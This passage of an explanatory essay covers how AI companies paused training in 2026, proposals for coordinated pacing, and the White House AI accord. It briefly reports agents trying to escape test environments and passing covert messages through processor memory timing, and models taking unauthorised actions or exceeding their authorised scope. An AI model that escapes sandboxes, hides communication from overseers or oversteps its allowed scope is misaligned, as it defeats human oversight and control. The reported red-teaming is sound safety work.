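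OpenAI used the 11 days to look for more security weaknesses. Teams of its own agents tried to break out of their test environments and found previously unknown software flaws. In one test, agents in separate environments passed messages to each other through tiny differences in the timing of a processor's memory. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and decided to train its most advanced models without live Internet access. No outside body had to agree before it restarted. The company found the fault, chose the repairs and judged them sufficient. This process is quick, but nobody else is in a position to notice if the company sets too low a standard.

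OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, but *The Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. The Astra line soon continued, and Epoch AI was already writing about GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

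It isn't clear who made these decisions at OpenAI. The November post attributes them to "we". Under the framework, Altman or his delegate has the authority, on the advisory group's recommendation. The post also introduces a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before it reaches customers. The Safety Advisory Group "may" look at the results. If that means the advisers see only some of them, whoever chooses which ones has a good deal of power.

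Anthropic's summer pause was similar to OpenAI's. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that the company had stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, in one of which its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions.

The November decision was different because nothing had gone wrong. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone *pretraining*, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said the delay was meant to hold the company to a higher standard of safety, and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Smaller research runs continue, which offsets some of the delay,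 according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety, security and compliance, and more than 100 other employees are making the same move.

The six-week delay is slightly shorter than the time a leading model has typically stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index. Amodei calls the delay substantial because, by his account, American laboratories are usually a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese ones by more than a year. Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic had been listed for only 11 days, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though one day's price can't show why people bought.

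All these decisions were faster than any in the earlier cases because nobody had to win over a group. But a company that pauses on its own can also resume whenever it chooses, and its rivals can carry on in the meantime. OpenAI says that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report.

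### Agreeing with competitors

*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer would pause some of its work and tell the others, who would pause similar work too, so that no laboratory would have to stop alone. They would study the danger, add precautions and resume once they had met agreed safety thresholds. The scheme could rely on public pressure, an agreement among the companies, a shared auditor or law.

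The idea came back in July 2026 in an employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Employees can put pressure on their employers, but the frameworks give them no part in the decision. On 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, independent evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as an employee. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate with each other and their governments on safety standards and the pace of development. Third, governments would extend this to other countries, including China.

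The steps need different amounts of agreement. A company can invite evaluators on its own, as Anthropic committed to do. Altman agreed with the call for pacing and made the same commitment. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote only "Dario is right." According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, neither reply endorsed the whole plan.

The second step raised a problem under competition law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce because such agreements raise prices for customers. A court could see a joint limit on training in much the same way. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Amodei therefore asked for an antitrust waiver that would let rival laboratories discuss such limits. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also endorsed a version of the proposal.

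Critics doubted the motives behind the call for a slower pace. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion article in The American Conservative, argues that pacing would protect established companies, since newcomers could not afford to comply with the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but asks whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked for a slower one. The leader does gain if everybody slows down together, which is a reason to have someone else set the limits but doesn't show that the limits would be wrong. Anthropic also later delayed its own model while its rivals were under no obligation to follow.

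The first joint text, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, did not address pace. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI) signed it on 29 September. It is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies agreed to four layers of checks: controls that monitor models in training and use, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that reviews the audits and has faults corrected.

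The accord has no formal means of enforcement. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that President Trump called it "morally binding" and notes doubts about how strict and clear the controls are. None of the four layers specifies when a company should pause. That is probably why six competitors could sign the accord on one afternoon, much as the IETF's AI Preferences group made progress by removing disputed terms.

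The companies agreed on dates later, at a meeting on 3 December. They would form their internal teams and hire their auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). That is 93 days after the signing. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the same day.

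In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement, and pacing. Under the pacing principle, the law would block companies from training or releasing models above certain thresholds unless safety had improved to match. A regulator could therefore ban a release, and a company's chief executive would no longer have the final say on the most dangerous models. Amodei still thinks that stopping AI development altogether is neither possible nor desirable.

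A few hours after the essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Before a model passed any limit, the company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. They left open who would enforce this and what governments would do. They argued that common standards would let companies keep building more capable models without putting careful companies at a disadvantage.

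Such limits need a measure that every laboratory accepts. OpenAI suggests *perplexity*, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text, and lower is better. It is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that came next. If those were 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. The result depends on the text and on how the model splits it into pieces, so two laboratories' figures are hard to compare. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges this, and also that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its figures, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from the company's internal code.

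Embedded evaluators could give rival laboratories credible information about each other's progress. Anthropic has begun working with some, and it also let METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examine its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A rival deciding whether to slow down would want to know this, and would be more likely to believe it from METR than from Anthropic.

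By early December 2026, the companies had done most of what needed no one else's consent:

| Step | Who had to agree | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing one's own training | One company | OpenAI and Anthropic have both done it |
| Embedded evaluators | One company | Anthropic has begun, and OpenAI has promised the same |
| Internal teams and outside auditors | Six companies, voluntarily | Due by 31 December |
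| Board committees' review of compliance | Six companies, voluntarily | Planned by 31 January 2027 |
| Common limits on capability | Competing laboratories | OpenAI has made a proposal without a means of enforcement |
| A legal limit on pace | Legislators | Amodei has published an outline |
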